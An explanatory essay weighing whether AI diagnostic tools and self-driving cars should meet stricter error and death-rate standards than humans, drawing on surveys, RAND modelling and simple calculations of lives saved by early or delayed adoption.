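Some hospital staff also want AI to make fewer mistakes than people. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a radiology department in Copenhagen that began using an AI to diagnose osteoarthritis from knee X-rays. The AI misdiagnosed the first patient. The team then asked colleagues at a morning meeting what error rates they would accept from human readers and from AI models on this task. The 44 respondents accepted an average error rate of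 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

In earlier tests, humans had made errors in 10–14% of cases and the AI in 13%. So the staff would roughly accept humans' existing error rate, but wanted the AI to halve its error rate.

This was an informal poll about a non-fatal condition, and the respondents included secretaries. Everyone answered both questions, with the one about humans first, which encourages comparison. The researchers also excluded a participant who would have accepted an 80% error rate from the AI. Including that person would raise the average acceptable error rates to 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for the AI, and shrink the gap from 4.5 points to 3.3.

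People can care much less about whether a human or an AI makes a decision when they have to weigh it against other things. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients with an eye disease ranked different ways of deciding on their treatment. Some commented that doctors shouldn't use AI at all, but the error rate and whether anybody checked the result affected the rankings much more than whether a human or an AI made the decision.

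Small changes to a survey about cars can also change its results a lot. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) reports that when the Chinese survey gave deaths per distance driven, half of participants accepted a death rate for self-driving cars that was 86% lower than the rate for human drivers. At that rate, the machine is about seven times as safe as a human driver, rather than four times. The survey also told people that American roads were about four times as safe as they are, which may have raised their expectations.

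Goodall describes another survey, by Nees, in which most of the 504 participants wanted self-driving cars to be safer than at least 95% of drivers. This target is strange because many drivers never crash. A car that had to match the safest 1% might not be allowed to crash at all, however far it drove.

### The lives lost by waiting

Slotkin argues that the double standard "allows people to die" by slowing the adoption of safer cars. Airbags are a precedent for keeping a safety technology that sometimes kills. Early airbags inflated so forcefully that they killed some people, mostly children and small adults. Regulators kept airbags in cars but let carmakers reduce the force. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reports that airbags had caused an estimated 320 deaths in the US by 2009 and that frontal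 airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017.

*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), from the policy research organisation RAND, describes a model of how delaying self-driving cars would affect the number of road deaths. In one scenario, Americans can buy self-driving cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070.

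The researchers tried 500 scenarios, and introducing the cars early never led to more deaths in the long run. But the results depend on users' assumptions about how fast people will adopt the cars and how fast the cars will improve, because the model doesn't predict either. RAND disclosed that one of the researchers, Nidhi Kalra, was married to the co-founder of a self-driving vehicle company.

A simpler calculation shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose 36,640 people would die on American roads every year without self-driving cars, as in 2025. Once introduced, the cars take over another 2.5% of all miles each year until they reach 50%. In each year,

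deaths avoided = 36,640 × share of miles × reduction in deaths per mile

Adding up 30 years gives these totals:

| Scenario | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|
| Start now, with 80% fewer deaths per mile | 293,000 |
| Start in ten years, with 80% fewer | 147,000 |
| Start now, with 10% fewer for ten years, then 80% fewer | 261,000 |
| Start now, with 20% more for ten years, then 80% fewer | 247,000 |
| Start now, with 10% fewer, and never improve | 37,000 |
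| Start now, with 80% fewer, but a backlash bans the cars after five years and they start again from zero in year 20 | 46,000 |

If the cars are already 80% safer, each year of delay means about 15,000 more deaths. Introducing cars early saves more lives even if they are only slightly safer at first, provided they improve. But if they never improve, or a backlash stops them for long enough, waiting for better cars would save more. Kalra recognises the danger of a backlash and thinks the right policy is probably between introducing cars that are barely better than average and waiting for nearly perfect ones.

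The calculation depends on some large assumptions. Waymo's cars haven't driven far enough for anyone to know that they prevent 80% of deaths, and their record on city streets may not carry over to rural roads. Total driving might also increase, and the people who switch might already be safer drivers than average.

Human driving could become safer too. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) objects to presenting the issue as a choice between accepting some deaths from self-driving cars and letting human drivers kill more people. Slotkin's own essay includes a good example of another option from Helsinki, which went a full year without a road death in 2024–25 after gradually lowering its speed limits over decades. But a city can both lower speed limits and allow robotaxis, so this is a better argument against relying only on self-driving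 cars than against introducing them.

The weakest part of Slotkin's argument is the link between harsh judgments and delay. He doesn't estimate how many years of delay public hostility causes, and robotaxis may be spreading slowly for other reasons, such as the cost of building them. Rachlinski and Wistrich think that people will eventually demand the technology if it proves safer, but that hostile judges could delay it. Even one year of delay would matter if the 80% figure is right.

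### A careful driver or an average one

Someone who accepts this calculation could still want to be stricter with machines. They might blame the machine or its maker more after a death, require a lower death rate, or investigate each death more thoroughly. These responses need different justifications.

The average driver is a poor safety standard. Goodall points out that a car as safe as the average driver is "somewhere between drunk and sober", since the average includes people who drink, speed and text. We don't accept slightly drunk taxi drivers, so we can reasonably reject a robotaxi that is only as safe as the average driver.

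Using recordings from the cars of more than 3,500 Americans, Goodall estimates that people crash 13.5 times per million miles when they are sober, rested, attentive and cautious, compared with 20.2 times across all driving. These figures are rough because they include minor bumps and because analysts judged how people normally drive from short clips. They support requiring machines to crash about a third less often than average, which is much less strict than the 75–80% reduction people ask for in surveys. Requiring a one-third reduction isn't a double standard, because we expect the same care from professional drivers.

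### When every car has the same fault

Koopman and Widen warn in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that a faulty software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes across a fleet before the company reversed it. Slotkin reports that Waymo recalled the software on all its vehicles in June 2026 after several cars entered closed sections of highway.

This possibility makes a good safety record less reassuring. Suppose a fleet drives a billion miles a year, over which we would expect about 11 deaths with human drivers. In a normal year the fleet causes 2 deaths, but once every 20 years a bad update causes another 100. The long-run average is

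2 + 100 / 20 = 7 deaths a year

The fleet is still safer than human drivers, but in 19 years out of 20 it would look much safer than it is.

The risk that many cars share the same fault is a strong reason to investigate every serious failure, including those that hurt nobody. It also supports requiring a lower death rate while the record is too short to include rare disasters. But it doesn't support more blame after a particular death, because what might have happened in other cars doesn't make the company's conduct in this case any worse.

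On the other hand, a company can correct a shared fault in all its cars at once.

### People who bear the risk

Pedestrians don't choose to share the street with a robotaxi the way its passengers choose to ride in it. Koopman and Widen cite an example from Goodall in which self-driving cars kill 1,000 fewer people inside cars but 100 more pedestrians. This saves 900 lives overall, but it puts pedestrians in more danger to make others safer. A 2020 European Commission report recommended that no category of road user face a greater risk than before.

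Pedestrians never agreed to the risk from self-driving cars. This is a good argument for requiring a lower overall death rate if the average would otherwise hide an increase for pedestrians. Each group's present risk is a sensible upper limit. The argument doesn't justify demanding that pedestrians be five times as safe as they are now, because they never agreed to the risk from human drivers either. The available figures suggest that Waymo's cars have lowered the risk to pedestrians. Slotkin reports 93% fewer pedestrian injuries than with human drivers, over more than 220 million miles.

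Averages can hide other differences too. Koopman and Widen imagine cars that halve deaths, but the people they still kill are all children getting on or off school buses. They also point out that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A company that tested its cars only on the safest roads could therefore seem to meet the public's demand for a car five times as safe, even if its cars drove no better than people do.

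Regulators should first investigate such differences further, with separate figures for different victims, roads and conditions. If the cars prove more dangerous in snow, regulators can tolerate fewer deaths there, or keep the cars off snowy roads, without banning them in Phoenix. The average alone doesn't show how much blame a company deserves for one death, but a company would deserve a lot of blame if it knew its cars endangered children and did nothing.

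People can also face extra risk for the benefit of those who use the roads later. In the scenario where early self-driving cars have 20% more deaths per mile than human drivers, about 9,000 extra people die in the first ten years, although introducing the cars saves far more lives afterwards. This is the hardest case to justify to the victims' families, and it is a good reason not to introduce cars that are more dangerous than human drivers merely because they might improve.

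### Companies that can fix the design

Unlike a driver who looks away for a moment, a company may have years to find a fault, engineers to fix it and a financial reason to postpone the work. Rachlinski and Wistrich accept that people "rightly expect more" from technology firms than from an ordinary taxi driver.

Koopman and Widen argue that a good overall record shouldn't excuse negligence in a particular case. They write that somebody who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". If a self-driving car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, they want the law to treat the car as it would a human driver and hold the manufacturer responsible.

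This supports blaming the company more when it knew, or should have known, about a fault it could have fixed at a reasonable cost. It also supports lowering the tolerated death rate as engineers find affordable ways to prevent more deaths. British regulators already apply a similar principle to safety in general by requiring companies to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable".

Profit is a weaker reason for a higher bar. Ordinary taxi companies make money too, and a company that makes money by preventing injuries isn't doing anything wrong. Profit matters most when a company delays a repair or hides a fault to save money.

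Greater liability needn't make safer cars unprofitable. Suppose courts award 40% more for each injury when a car is driving itself. That is the larger of two differences that Rachlinski and Wistrich have reported from their experiment on damages (the other is about 29%). If a company's cars caused 80% fewer injuries, it would still pay out about 72% less in total than human drivers would:

0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28

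But motorists and their insurers now pay for most of the injuries that human drivers cause, while a robotaxi company would have to pay for all the injuries its own cars cause. The company might therefore expand more slowly, even though society as a whole would pay less for injuries.

### Nobody to punish or forgive

Slotkin finds a machine's mistakes hard to forgive partly because a car can't feel remorse and punishing it would be pointless. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest something similar about hospitals. A human colleague can learn from a mistake, but regulators usually approve medical AI in a fixed form that keeps giving the same answer.

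It makes little sense to respond by blaming the car more. A machine's lack of remorse also doesn't justify tolerating fewer deaths from it, unless the threat of punishment would have made it safer. Fear of prison may stop some people from driving drunk, but software can't get drunk. Its makers do need a reason to be careful, and regulators can give them one by fining them or suspending their permits.

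When nobody was driving, a family loses an explanation, an apology and the assurance that it won't happen again. That loss is a reason to investigate more thoroughly and make somebody at the company answer for the results. The University of Michigan's health system began doing this for medical errors in 2001, telling patients about its errors, explaining them and offering compensation when it was at fault. Slotkin writes that new claims and lawsuits then fell, and that apologies worked best when patients could see that the hospital had changed something.

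### Strictness may be what makes machines safe

Chu and colleagues suggest that harsh judgments of machines could be useful because they pressure companies to improve a new technology. If so, self-driving cars might be safe partly because people react so strongly to their failures. After Elaine Herzberg's death, Uber changed its cars so that their emergency braking could stay on during tests.

Suppose strict regulation delays the cars in the earlier calculation by one year but makes them permanently safer. The delay costs no lives overall if

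reduction after the delay = 80% × 10 / 9.5 ≈ 84%

The 10 and 9.5 are the cars' shares of all miles added up over the 30 years, first without the delay and then with it. An improvement from 80% to just over 84% would therefore make up for a year of waiting. This is probably the best argument for a lower tolerated death rate, but it holds only if the cars wouldn't have improved as much without the delay. RAND's researchers instead assume that cars improve faster by driving more.

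Strict public reactions can also give companies bad incentives. If the public punishes a company equally for a harmless stop and a dangerous mistake, its engineers may prioritize the failures that look worst on video. Companies may also hide faults if they see another company punished for reporting one. So the argument mainly supports investigation, with extra blame for negligence and concealment, as in the Cruise case.

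### What defenders of early adoption answer

Defenders of early adoption can accept most of these points and still object to a high bar. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* argues that driverless cars should be judged on whether they are safer than human drivers, not on whether they are perfect. If regulators keep a safer car off the road, a more dangerous human driver usually takes its place. The people who die as a result don't appear in any report about robotaxis, and no company is held responsible for their deaths.

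That is a strong reply to anyone who would tolerate only a fifth as many deaths from machines as from people. If a car really causes half as many deaths under the same conditions, and no group is worse off, banning it means choosing more deaths. Investigating crashes more thoroughly doesn't have this effect, because the cars can usually stay on the road during the investigation. Slotkin himself wants more scrutiny. He proposes requiring every operator to report its crashes per mile and by location, and having regulators check the figures against police and insurance records.

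Early adopters still have to show that a car is safer, which is much harder when the advantage is small. We would expect a car with 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers to have about one death in 430 million miles. If it had one, that distance would be roughly enough to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the national average. A car with 10% fewer deaths would typically need more than 20 billion miles. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in June 2026, driving 20 billion miles would take about a century.

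A regulator who asks for direct evidence about deaths will therefore approve very safe cars long before slightly safer ones, even if the regulator has no prejudice against machines. Injury data can shorten the wait, because injuries are much more common than deaths. But once a company has good evidence that its cars are safer for everyone they affect, uncertainty is no longer a reason to demand that the cars be four or five times as safe.
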